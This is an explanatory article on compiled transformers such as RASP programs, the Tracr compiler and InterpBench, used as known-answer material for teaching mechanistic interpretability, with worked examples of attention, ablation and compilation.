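# Compiled transformers with known circuits as teaching material for interpretability

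## Transformers, circuits and the use of a known answer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. Engineers choose its architecture and training data, but training sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, so nobody writes the algorithm it ends up using. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out that algorithm by studying the inside of the network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to reverse-engineering a complicated binary into readable source code.

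To make a compiled transformer, someone writes a short program, and a compiler computes weights that make a transformer carry it out, instead of training the network. The result runs like any other transformer, but its author knows what every part is for. Students can therefore search it for the algorithm with the tools researchers use on trained networks, then compare their answer with the program.

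### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. In a language model these are words or pieces of words; in small teaching networks they are usually single letters or digits. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and from then on keeps one vector for every position in the sequence. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. In a network with two attention layers (a) and two MLP layers (m), the stream at the end is therefore a plain sum:

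h = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

Here h₀ is the starting vector, which encodes the token and its position. Layers only add to the stream, so whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. The stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

A small task illustrates the two types of layer. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Google DeepMind's compiler of the same name, uses a network that outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input "xacx", the correct output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

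An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear step, commonly one that sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. With enough width, it can approximate almost any function of what the stream holds at that position. In the example, an MLP layer converts each letter into an indicator, 1 for x and 0 for anything else, so "xacx" becomes 1, 0, 0, 1.

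Attention heads move information between positions, and one attention layer can contain several of them. For every position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions it can read from. It derives one vector from the reading position (the query) and one from each candidate position (the key), takes the dot product of each pair, and rescales the scores so that they sum to one. The resulting table of weights, A, is the attention pattern. A separate matrix, W, determines what the head copies. At position i the head adds this to the stream:

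Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W hⱼ

where hⱼ is the vector at position j. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the two parts are separable: A settles where information comes from, and W settles which information travels. In the example, the head spreads its attention evenly over all positions up to the current one and copies the indicator. At the fourth position it adds (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4, or 1/2, which is the answer.

### How a network stores a variable

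Every variable in the algorithm has to occupy part of the stream. One-hot storage reserves a separate dimension for each value the variable can take, so with three possible positions, the second is (0, 1, 0). Numerical storage puts the value in a single dimension as a number, in this case 2. One-hot storage makes matching easy because attention patterns come from dot products, and the dot product of two one-hot vectors is 1 when the values agree and 0 when they differ. Numerical storage uses fewer dimensions and suits averages, so the indicator and the running fraction in the example take one dimension each.

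The same algorithm can represent a variable as a one-hot vector or as a single number. Lindner and colleagues used training to compress a compiled sorting network into a smaller residual stream. The original network stored each token's target position as a one-hot vector. The compressed version still sorted almost perfectly, but it seemed to store the target position as a number in a single dimension. A student who knew the program and looked only for the one-hot vector would have missed the variable.

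Networks may also store more variables than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap, which is called superposition. For example, three arrows of length 1, drawn on a sheet of paper from one point and 120 degrees apart, can represent three variables in two dimensions. When only the first variable is active, the stream holds the first arrow. Reading along that arrow gives 1, while reading along either of the others gives −1/2, and a step that sets negative numbers to zero removes this interference. When two variables are active, their arrows add up, and each reads 1/2 instead of 1. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the information is lost. But if each variable is rarely active, two are active together even more rarely, so the network can store three variables in two dimensions with few errors.

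*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Superposition would explain why many single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but such neurons can also arise without it. An unmodified Tracr network has no superposition, because the compiler gives each variable its own dimensions.

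### Circuits and the three replacements

A component is one attention head or one MLP layer. An edge connects one component's output to a later component. Because all outputs pass through the same stream, each component can have an edge to any component in a later layer. A circuit is the set of components and edges that carries out a given task.

A circuit may need only a small part of a network, as the letter-counting example shows. Attention and MLP layers alternate, starting with attention, so the compiled network has four components: a head, an MLP layer, a second head and a second MLP layer. The first head and the second MLP layer do nothing. With the input and output as end points, there are fifteen possible edges, and the circuit uses four. The input sends the letters to the first MLP layer and the positions to the second head. The first MLP layer sends the indicator to the second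 head, which sends the fraction to the output.

Researchers look for an unknown circuit by replacing a component's activation (the values it outputs) while the network runs and checking whether the result changes. They commonly make this replacement in one of three ways.

In an interchange intervention, as *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) defines it, the network runs on a base input, but the chosen component takes the activation it would have on another input, the source. Researchers also call this resample ablation. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average activation over a dataset, and zero ablation uses zeros.

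The table shows each of them applied to the MLP layer that computes the indicator, on the input "xacx". The mean is based on an assumed dataset in which a quarter of the letters at every position are x.

| Replacement | Indicator that reaches the head | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Interchange, with source "accx" | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 |
| Mean | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
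| Zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

All three methods reveal that the MLP layer matters, but each can mislead. Zero ablation sets the indicator to 0, which here means "not an x". On an input such as "abca" this would change nothing, and a careless student might conclude that the layer is idle. Mean ablation gives the head a value, 1/4, that the indicator never takes in normal running. An interchange intervention supplies only values that the layer produces, but the choice of source matters. Using "xbbx" as the source gives the same indicator as before and leaves the output unchanged, so experimenters try many sources.

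Researchers can use the same operations to test a whole circuit. They replace everything outside the circuit and measure how well it still reproduces the full network's output. They call this the circuit's faithfulness.

### The case for a known answer

Suppose a student studies a trained network and reports that a certain head copies the previous token. The attention pattern looks right on a handful of sentences, and replacing the head damages the output. The account is plausible, but neither the student nor the instructor can determine whether it is correct, because the network has no source program to check it against.

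Published accounts by experts can have the same problem. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Tigges and colleagues had described it in 2024 as a previous-token head, but over 150 samples of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. The label may still fit the task on which Tigges and colleagues studied the head, but a marker who used it as the answer key would be grading students against a description that holds less than half the time on general text.

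Faithfulness alone does not establish that an extracted circuit is the correct one, because several circuits can preserve the same behaviour. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained networks to predict steps in simple logical proofs and extracted circuits from them. Two of the networks seemed to share most of their important attention heads, but much of this overlap disappeared when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with a much-studied language-model circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Different combinations of search method and metric found different parts of the circuit, and no combination found all of it.

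Gupta and colleagues argue that we can trust a procedure for checking circuits only after we have seen that it can distinguish true circuits from false ones. This test requires networks whose true circuits are known, and we don't know the true circuits of any trained networks of interest. Circuits that human experts have worked out by hand can be used instead, but they take a lot of work to find and may be wrong. The alternative is to build a network around a known circuit.

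Lindner and colleagues compare the usual practice of interpretability to inventing a microscope lens without pointing it at well-understood shapes. A compiled transformer can serve as one of these shapes because its circuit is already known. If a method fails to find the two working components of the letter-counting network, either the method or the person using it is at fault, and it is possible to find out which.

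Compiled transformers also have a practical advantage for teaching, because an instructor with a compiler can write a new program for every class. The answers for famous circuits are published, so students can look them up, and Haklay and colleagues found signs that the language model behind their automated analyst had memorised at least one.

Lindner and colleagues call compiled models "a powerful didactic tool" for forming a concrete idea of how transformers could work. They argue that even unrealistic compiled networks are arrangements of weights that training could in principle reach. The claim about teaching is the opinion of the people who built the compiler, and they did not test whether anyone learned better with compiled models. They also consider it unlikely that anyone will compile a full language model, and they advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum bar for an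 interpretability method.

### From RASP to tests of AI agents

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav began this line of work with *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), which introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Their software worked out how many layers and heads a program would need but did not produce the weights. To get a working network, they trained one, in some cases to match the program's attention patterns as well as its answers. On one counting task, a network trained this way reached 99.9 per cent accuracy.

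Tracr removed the training step in 2023 by computing the weights directly from the program. However, most of the weights in its networks are zero, which is unusual. In 2024 Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench, a set of 86 networks that follow known circuits, most of them taken from Tracr. They trained these networks so that the weights would resemble those of ordinary networks.

By 2026 researchers were using these tools for several purposes, including investigating whether trained transformers contain simple programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked back from small trained networks to RASP code. They often recovered short, readable programs from networks that also handled inputs longer than those in training. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*,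 Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to explain what each of 163 components does across 84 InterpBench circuits, much the same exercise that an instructor might set a student.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used known circuits to test the scoring methods. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, they compared pairs of equally large circuits and found that the circuit that reproduces the network's answers less well sometimes gets the higher faithfulness score. On one InterpBench network, this happened in 1.2 per cent of pairs of altered circuits when they scored with interchange interventions, and in 70.1 per cent when they scored with zero ablation. Part of that difference may arise because they also used interchange interventions to decide which circuit in each pair was better.

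## Writing the algorithm as a RASP program

A RASP program consists of a few steps, each of which works on the whole input sequence at once. Weiss and colleagues gave every step a counterpart in a transformer, so a RASP program for a task is also a sketch of a transformer that performs it.

### Variables and operations

Most variables in RASP are s-ops (short for sequence operators), which hold one value for each position of the input. Of the two built-in s-ops, `tokens` is the input itself and `indices` numbers the positions from 0. For the input "hi", `tokens` is h, i and `indices` is 0, 1. The programmer defines an s-op once, and RASP computes its values for any input.

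Elementwise operations, the counterpart of MLP layers, build a new s-op by computing each position separately. For "hi", `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, and `tokens == "h"` gives true, false. These operations can also include conditions. For example, `tokens if indices % 2 == 0 else "-"` turns "hello" into "h-l-o".

A program moves information between positions with `select` followed by `aggregate`. The `select` operation takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison. It returns a selector, which is a table with a row for each reading position and a column for each position it could read from. An entry is "yes" if the comparison holds between that column's key and that row's query. The `aggregate` operation takes the selector and a sequence of values and, for each row, averages the values at the positions marked "yes".

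Weiss's lecture slides contain a small example with keys 2, 0, 0, queries 0, 1, 2, the comparison "equals" and values 1, 2, 4:

| | Key 2 (value 1) | Key 0 (value 2) | Key 0 (value 4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 0 | no | yes | yes | (2 + 4)/2 = 3 |
| Query 1 | no | no | no | 0 |
| Query 2 | yes | no | no | 1 |

The middle row selects nothing, so it gets a default value, which is 0 unless the programmer sets another. The bottom row selects a single value, which RASP copies without averaging, so a program can also move values that can't be averaged, such as letters.

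In symbols, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the selector for keys k, queries q and comparison p is

Sᵢⱼ = p(kⱼ, qᵢ)

and, wherever a row selects something, the result of aggregating values v is

sᵢ = Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ vⱼ / Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ

Dividing each row of S by its number of yes entries gives an attention pattern that weights the selected positions equally. Programs can also combine selectors with "and", "or" and "not".

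### Three programs, line by line

The letter-counting network of the previous section comes from a program like this one:

```
is_x  = indicator(tokens == "x");
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=);
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x);
```

The first line computes the indicator and corresponds to the MLP layer. The other two lines describe the attention head. The selector `prevs` compares positions with positions, and each row selects every position up to and including its own. The last line averages the indicator over those positions. This order leaves the first head in the compiled network idle, because attention comes first in each layer and there is nothing to average until an MLP layer has computed the indicator.

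A histogram program replaces each token with the number of times it occurs:

```
same_tok = select(tokens, tokens, ==);
hist     = selector_width(same_tok);
```

Each row of `same_tok` represents one position in the input and is true wherever the input has the same token as that position. `selector_width` then counts the true entries in each row, so "hello" becomes 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

Counting is harder than it looks because attention averages values instead of adding them. Weiss's exercise slides lead students to this problem through a simpler task, computing the length of the input. The obvious program selects every position and sends a 1 from each, but the average is then always 1. The correct program sends a 1 from position 0 and a 0 from every other position. For an input of length n, the average is 1/n, which an elementwise operation inverts to give n.

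RASP builds `selector_width` on the same idea. In "hello", the first "l" selects both l's, and the program adds position 0 to the selection, for a total of three positions. Only position 0 sends a 1, so the average is 1/3 and its inverse is 3. The program then subtracts 1 to get 2, because the "h" at position 0 should not have counted. At position 0 itself, the program subtracts nothing, because the "h" belongs in its own count. A second attention head checks which case applies.

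If every input begins with a special beginning-of-sequence token, the program never counts that token, so it can always subtract 1 and needs only one head. Weiss and colleagues suggest that trained transformers may use such neutral tokens in the same way. This might partly explain why many heads in BERT, an early language model, attend to separator tokens.

Reversal needs the length as well, which RASP supplies as the s-op `length`:

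```
opposite = length - indices - 1;
flip     = select(indices, opposite, ==);
reverse  = aggregate(flip, tokens);
```

For "abc", `length` is 3, 3, 3 and `opposite` is 2, 1, 0. Each row of `flip` is therefore true only at the mirror-image position, and the last line copies the token from that position to give "cba".

We can work out from the program how many layers and attention heads the network needs. Every `aggregate` needs a head in a later layer than the heads that produce its inputs, although two `aggregate` operations in the same layer can share a head if they use the same selector. Reversal takes two layers with one head each, because `length` uses one `aggregate` and `flip` depends on the result. The histogram takes one layer with two heads, or one head if there is a beginning-of-sequence token.

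### What RASP forbids and what it leaves out

RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The output is always as long as the input. Whether one position reads from another depends only on the key and query of that pair, so a third position can affect this only if an earlier step has already brought its information into one of the two.

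Programmers used to loops have to find parallel solutions. In long addition, for example, a carry can travel through any number of digits. Alexander Rush and Gail Weiss solve this in a 2023 blog post called *Thinking Like Transformers*, the same title as the original paper. For 683 + 345, the program first adds each column separately, which gives 0, 9, 12, 8 from thousands to units. It then marks each column according to the sum to its right: 1 if that sum is above 9, 0 if it is below 9, and "<" if it is exactly 9, because then the carry depends on the columns further right. The marks are <, 1, 0, 0. Two layers of attention replace every "<" at once with the nearest 0 or 1 to its right, giving 1, 1, 0, 0. Adding these to the column sums and keeping the last digits gives 1, 0, 2, 8. The whole program has six layers, however long the numbers are.

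RASP cannot express some things that real transformers do. A selector either selects a position or doesn't, while a real head can give one position 70 per cent of its attention and another 30. The shortest program that Weiss and colleagues found for checking two types of bracket matches each closing bracket to the *last* suitable opening bracket, which requires scores and a way to choose the highest. RASP has no operation for this, so they had to imagine one. Without it, the program needs four layers instead of three. RASP also has no counterpart to layer normalisation, a rescaling step in ordinary transformers, and a program doesn't specify how many dimensions the residual stream needs.

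RASP programs also return one definite value at each position, while a language model returns a probability for every possible next token. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a version of RASP in which positions read only from earlier ones, and takes the last output value as the predicted next token. This is closer to how a language model works, but it still gives a single prediction without probabilities. Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, because nobody can write one as an explicit program in any language.

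RASP is too permissive in one respect. It allows almost any elementwise operation, because a wide enough MLP can approximate nearly any function. A RASP program can therefore easily compute parity (whether the input contains an odd number of 1s) by counting the 1s and taking the remainder after dividing by 2, but transformers struggle to learn parity. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) uses C-RASP, a variant of the language that cannot express parity. Transformers trained on parity and three other tasks outside C-RASP had low accuracy at every input length, while those trained on sorting, which C-RASP can express, were nearly perfect even on longer inputs. So a student's working RASP program is weak evidence that a transformer would learn the same solution in training. Rush and Weiss warn readers to use only elementwise operations that a simple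 neural network could compute.

### Whether trained transformers needed the predicted size

Weiss and colleagues tested their size predictions on eight tasks. For each task, they wrote a RASP program, worked out the number of layers and heads it needed, and trained four ordinary transformers of that size on sequences of up to 100 tokens. The training data contained inputs and correct outputs but not the program. On seven tasks, the best of the four transformers reached at least 99.5 per cent accuracy. On the eighth, which was to list the distinct tokens from most to least frequent, the best reached 96 per cent.

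So the predicted size was enough, or nearly enough. To find out whether it was also necessary, they trained smaller networks on seven of the tasks. When they removed a layer, they also tried doubling the number of heads per layer, in case any drop in accuracy came from having fewer heads overall. The table gives average accuracies as percentages. "Double histogram" means counting, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. In the bracket tasks, the network labels each position by whether the brackets so far are balanced, could still become balanced, or can no longer be balanced.

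| Task | Predicted layers, heads | At predicted size | One head fewer | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, heads doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 2, 1 | 99.9 | – | 23.1 | 41.2 |
| Histogram | 1, 2 | 99.9 | 91.9 | – | – |
| Double histogram | 2, 2 | 99.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| Sorting | 2, 1 | 99.8 | – | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Tokens by frequency | 3, 2 | 93.9 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| Brackets, one type | 2, 1 | 99.3 | – | 96.9 | 96.4 |
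| Brackets, two types | 3, 1 | 99.7 | – | 98.8 | 94.1 |

Without a second layer, accuracy falls sharply on reversal and the double histogram, by only a few points on the bracket tasks, and hardly at all on sorting. Weiss and colleagues looked at the one-layer sorting networks and found fairly uniform attention. They attribute this to the networks exploiting the limited alphabet of 100 tokens. One head that attends to the whole sequence can count how often each token occurs, and those counts determine which token belongs at each position. The RASP program makes no assumption about the alphabet and sorts by computing a target position for every token. It gives an upper limit on the size the task requires, but a trained network may need fewer layers or heads if it uses a different algorithm.

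The attention patterns were also mixed. In the histogram task with a beginning-of-sequence token, the trained head attended to identical tokens and to position 0, closely matching the program's selector. In reversal, the second-layer head matched `flip`, but the first-layer head attended more to the last position, whereas the program computes `length` by attending equally to all positions. The network apparently computed the input's length in another way.

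Weiss and colleagues then supervised the attention directly on three harder tasks (double histogram, sorting and tokens by frequency), penalising the network during training for every difference between its attention and the program's selectors. All three networks predicted at least 99 per cent of output tokens correctly, and plots of their attention looked much like the selectors. On tokens by frequency, accuracy was 99.9 per cent, up from 96 for the best network without this supervision. Some of that gain may come from longer training, since the supervised networks had 250 passes through the data and the others had 100. The experiment establishes that ordinary transformers can carry out these programs, though training had to push them towards doing so.

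### RASP in the classroom

The simplest way to start is with RASPy, Rush's Python version of RASP, which the 2023 blog post introduced. It draws every selector as a grid, with keys along the top, queries down the left side, values at the bottom and results on the right. RASPy's aggregation adds up the selected values, whereas RASP's averages them. This makes counting easy, but Rush and Weiss note that RASPy's layer count may be as low as half what an averaging transformer would need. An instructor who wants students to predict the size of a network should use RASP or explain the difference.

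Calvin University's *Programming with Self-Attention* is a notebook built on RASPy, for a pair of half-semester courses on machine learning. Students begin with elementwise operations, for example turning "hello" into "BACCC" by replacing the first token with B, every "e" with A and everything else with C. Then they meet two expressions that look almost the same:

```
(key(tokens) == query('e')).value(1)
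(key('e') == query(tokens)).value(1)
```

For "hello", the first counts the e's and writes 1 at every position. Students predict what the second does and discuss it with their partners before running it. The result is 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, because only the position holding the "e" has a matching query, and it matches all five keys. This exercise targets confusion between the position that reads and the position being read, which students can easily carry into later work. The notebook then covers the histogram and marking every consonant that follows a vowel. In Calvin University's *Part 1*, another version of the lab, students count opening and closing brackets up to each position and compare the two numbers, then implement self-attention themselves.

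Rush and Weiss's puzzles are harder. The first ones are copying the token at a given position to all other positions and shifting a sequence to the right. The next ones are finding the minimum, right-aligning a padded sequence and splitting a sum at the plus sign, and the last is the long addition described above. Some later solutions reuse earlier ones, as when the addition program uses the code for shifting and splitting. Finding the minimum takes two layers. In the first, each position counts how many others come before it in sorted order, and in the second, all positions read from the one whose count is 0. Rush and Weiss also provide a copy of the puzzles without solutions.

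Weiss also taught RASP in a 90-minute tutorial at CERN in February 2024. She presented it as a counterpart to finite state machines, which computer scientists use to reason about recurrent networks, an older type of network that reads its input one token at a time. In one of the discussion questions at the end of the slides, she asks why RASP can compute parity when another researcher had proved that transformers in which each head attends to a single position cannot.

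In March 2025 Weiss ran a one-hour online practical session for the French research group LIFT. Its slides contain eleven exercises with solutions, ranging from replacing every "a" with "!" to sorting. They include the failed attempt at computing length, along with a two-layer version and a single-layer version that work. The session then covered how a network could use stored knowledge to answer the question "Who is Ben's sister's husband?" A network that has memorised the facts must first look up that Ben's sister is Sally, then look up Sally's husband in a later layer. Since either step might require any of the facts, the network may have to store the same facts in both layers.

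Students in an interpretability course at the Bau Lab, a university research group, discussed RASP in November 2024. Kwon and Rager (2024) summarise the session in *RASP*. Bada Kwon was not convinced that RASP would scale to problems that need deeper and more complicated transformers. The class had also read about a method that restricts a transformer during training so that its weights translate directly into code, and Kwon asked whether a network trained this way learns the same thing as an ordinary one. The sorting experiment gives some support to that worry, since even unrestricted networks of different sizes can solve the same task in different ways.

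In the Calvin, CERN and LIFT materials, students write programs and inspect selectors, but they do not search the weights of a compiled network for an algorithm. None of these materials measures what students learned.

### Where to find programs

An instructor who sets a circuit-finding exercise needs programs that students have not seen. Tracr, which accepts most of RASP, comes with a small library that includes versions of the three programs above. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides a larger set of 121 programs with their compiled transformers. Most of these programs have three to ten RASP operations, but the longest has 43, and the largest network has 2.7 million parameters. The number of operations is a reasonable guide to difficulty, and a better one than the number of lines. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists TracrBench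 and the 86 programs of InterpBench as the benchmarks of this kind.

Thurnherr and Scheurer had hoped that language models would write the RASP programs. Given 20 worked examples and five attempts per task, GPT-4-turbo wrote correct programs for 57 of 101 tasks, mostly the easy ones. It solved 96 per cent of them in Python. They blamed the small amount of RASP in the training data and expected the problem to shrink as models improved. These results are from 2024 and are a poor guide to what current models can do.

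Programs can also be generated at random. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) describes a procedure that starts from `tokens` and `indices`, repeatedly applies randomly chosen operations to whatever is available, and stops when everything has merged into a single output. This gives an unlimited supply, but Thurnherr and Scheurer object that such programs are often hard to decipher and do not correspond to realistic algorithms. A student could find every component of the circuit and still be unable to give it a sensible purpose. *The Shape of a Program* (2026) uses a technique that is more useful for teaching, rewriting half of its RASP programs with extra steps that never change the output. An instructor could add such steps as decoys to test whether students can tell which components affect the output.

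Whether a person or a machine writes the program, the five checks that Thurnherr and Scheurer applied to every candidate are worth copying. They ran the program to check for errors, compared its output with that of an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, and put it through Tracr's validator, which catches some programs that would not translate correctly into a transformer. They then compiled the program and ran the compiled transformer on the same 1,000 inputs.

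## Compiling the program into weights and checking the result

Tracr takes a RASP program written in Python and returns a transformer with all its weights filled in. The user also supplies the vocabulary and the maximum input length, because the compiler has to list every value that each variable could take. The letter-counting program, which Lindner and colleagues call `frac_prevs`, compiles and runs like this:

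```python
from tracr.rasp import rasp
from tracr.compiler import compiling

is_x  = rasp.numerical(rasp.tokens == "x")
prevs = rasp.Select(rasp.indices, rasp.indices, rasp.Comparison.LEQ)
frac  = rasp.numerical(rasp.Aggregate(prevs, is_x, default=0))

model = compiling.compile_rasp_to_model(
    frac, vocab={"a", "b", "c", "x"}, max_seq_len=5, compiler_bos="BOS")
out = model.apply(["BOS", "x", "a", "c", "x"])
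```

Every input has to start with the beginning-of-sequence token, here "BOS". The first entry in `out.decoded` is for that token, and the rest are the answer (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2) as decimals.

### From program to network in six steps

First, Tracr turns the program into a graph. `tokens` and `indices` are the starting points, the output is the end point, and every operation in between is a node. In `frac_prevs`, one path to the output runs from `tokens` through `is_x`, and another runs from `indices` through the selector `prevs`.

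Second, Tracr works through the graph and lists the possible values of each variable, sometimes including values that never occur. For reversal with a maximum length of 5, it combines every length from 0 to 5 with every position from 0 to 4. This gives `length - indices - 1` ten possible values, from −5 to 4, although only 0 to 4 occur. The extra values are harmless, but each one takes up a dimension.

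Third, Tracr translates each operation separately into a small piece of network. Elementwise operations become MLPs, and each `select` with its `aggregate` becomes an attention head. Tracr writes these pieces in Craft, an intermediate language that Lindner and colleagues compare to the assembly code between an ordinary program and machine code. Dimensions in Craft have names, such as `tokens:x` for "this token is x", so a piece can read from `tokens:x` and write to `is_x` before Tracr assigns those dimensions positions in the vector.

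Fourth, Tracr assigns the pieces to layers, which come in pairs of attention followed by MLP. It chooses the pair for each operation based on the length of the longest path from the input to that operation. `is_x` is one step from the input, so it goes into the first pair, where the attention layer is unused. `frac` is two steps away, so it goes into the second pair, where the MLP layer is unused. If one stage contains only heads and the next only MLPs, Tracr puts both into the same pair. The order is always correct, but the network is sometimes larger than necessary.

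Independent operations can share a layer. Lindner and colleagues' `pair_balance` program computes the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing brackets. It runs two copies of `frac_prevs` side by side and subtracts in the second MLP layer, so it has no more layers than a single copy.

Fifth, Tracr builds the residual stream by placing the dimensions of all the variables side by side. Sixth, it converts the Craft model into ordinary weight matrices. It merges the pieces that share a layer and splits each head's matrices into the query, key, value and output matrices that transformer software requires. Only this last step depends on which neural network library is used. Tracr's version produces a model for Haiku, a Python library.

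Each variable has its own dimensions, so the variables occupy orthogonal subspaces, and changing one leaves the others unchanged. This lets components read each variable exactly, whereas if two variables shared a dimension, a component reading one would also pick up the other. The separation also makes the network larger, because a variable keeps its dimensions in every layer even if only one layer uses it.

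### How an MLP computes a function

For a one-hot variable, the MLP is a lookup table. To compute `is_x`, its first matrix needs only one non-zero entry, which connects `tokens:x` to `is_x` with weight 1. The second matrix copies the result into the residual stream.

A function of two one-hot variables needs one hidden unit for every pair of values. If xᵢ is 1 when the first variable has its i-th value, and yⱼ is 1 when the second has its j-th value, the hidden unit for that pair computes

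hᵢⱼ = ReLU(xᵢ + yⱼ − 1)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The unit is 1 if both values match and 0 otherwise. The second matrix then connects each unit to the right answer for its pair. Subtracting a position from a length in the reversal program takes 6 × 5 = 30 hidden units, half of them for combinations that never occur together.

Numerical variables have no separate dimension for each value, so Tracr divides the number line into intervals, one around each value it expects. The MLP gives a constant output within each interval and changes quickly between them. Two hidden units can make one of these steps at a threshold t:

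step(x) = ReLU(100(x − t) + 1) − ReLU(100(x − t))

Each step is 0 up to t − 0.01, rises linearly to 1 at t, and stays there. By adding steps of different heights, an MLP can produce any list of outputs for a known list of inputs. Its output may be wrong between those inputs, which matters when students replace an activation with an average that the network would never produce itself.

### The letter-counting network in numbers

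The compiled `frac_prevs` network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. The input takes up 12 of these dimensions. Six encode the token (a, b, c, x, the BOS token and a padding token), five encode the position, and one, called `one`, is always 1. The remaining two dimensions are `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

The working attention head uses two matrices, which Lindner and colleagues call W_QK and W_OV. W_QK scores pairs of positions, and W_OV copies information. Since positions are one-hot, each pair corresponds to a single entry of W_QK. Tracr sets that entry to 100 if the selector's comparison is true and to 0 if it is false. For `prevs` with five positions, this gives a triangle of fifteen entries, each equal to 100. One more entry connects `one` to `tokens:BOS` and gives the BOS token a score of 50 from every position. W_OV has a single nonzero entry, from `is_x` to `frac_prevs`.

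The head converts its scores into attention weights with the softmax function:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the score that position i gives to position j. The table follows the input BOS, x, a, c, x through the network.

| Token | Input dimensions equal to 1 | `is_x` after first MLP layer | Scores for BOS, x, a, c, x | `frac_prevs` after second attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
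| BOS | `tokens:BOS`, `one` | 0 | 50, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| x | `tokens:x`, `indices:0`, `one` | 1 | 50, 100, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| a | `tokens:a`, `indices:1`, `one` | 0 | 50, 100, 100, 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| c | `tokens:c`, `indices:2`, `one` | 0 | 50, 100, 100, 100, 0 | 1/3 |
| x | `tokens:x`, `indices:3`, `one` | 1 | 50, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 1/2 |

In the row for "c", each of the three selected positions gets a weight of

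1 / (3 + e⁻⁵⁰ + e⁻¹⁰⁰)

which is 1/3 to more than twenty decimal places. The BOS token gets about 6 × 10⁻²³, and the unselected "x" at the end gets even less. The head then averages the indicators 1, 0 and 0 to give 1/3.

The BOS score of 50 handles rows where the selector picks nothing. The ordinary positions all score 0 in these rows, so the BOS token gets nearly all the attention, and W_OV makes it contribute the default value, 0. Without the BOS token, all the scores would be equal and the head would average over the whole input, as if the selector had picked everything. According to DeepMind's Tracr documentation, this is why every input must start with the BOS token.

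### Counting and sorting

Tracr treats `selector_width` as a single operation and compiles it into a head followed by an MLP, using the one-head method from the previous section. The head scores the BOS token at 100 instead of 50, so it always attends to that token along with the w selected positions. The average is therefore

x = 1/(1 + w)

and the MLP recovers the count as w = 1/x − 1. The MLP also clears what the operation has written at the BOS position, because other components expect to find nothing there except the token itself.

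For counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the MLP receives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The midpoints between neighboring values are 7/24, 5/12 and 3/4. The MLP could recover the count by starting from 3 and subtracting 1 for each midpoint the input exceeds. An input of 1/3 exceeds only 7/24, so the result is 3 − 1 = 2.

Larger counts are harder to separate. The values for 9 and 10 are 1/10 and 1/11, which differ by 0.009, less than the 0.01 width of the ramp in the step function above. Tracr's `mlp_exactness` setting, which defaults to 100, controls how sharply its MLPs distinguish neighbouring values. The recommended range in the code is 1 to 100, because very large weights can cause numerical errors. An instructor who compiles a counting program for long inputs should therefore test it at those lengths.

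The program `sort_unique` uses such counts to sort numbers that are all different:

```
less       = select(tokens, tokens, <);
target_pos = selector_width(less);
reads_from = select(target_pos, indices, ==);
result     = aggregate(reads_from, tokens);
```

On the input 3, 1, 2, each token counts the tokens smaller than itself:

| Token | Smaller tokens | Output of first head | `target_pos` |
|---|---|---|---|
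| 3 | 1, 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first MLP layer writes `target_pos` as a one-hot variable so that the second head can compare it with positions. Position 0 then reads the token whose target is 0, which is the 1. Positions 1 and 2 read the 2 and the 3 in the same way, so the output is 1, 2, 3. The program does not use the second MLP layer.

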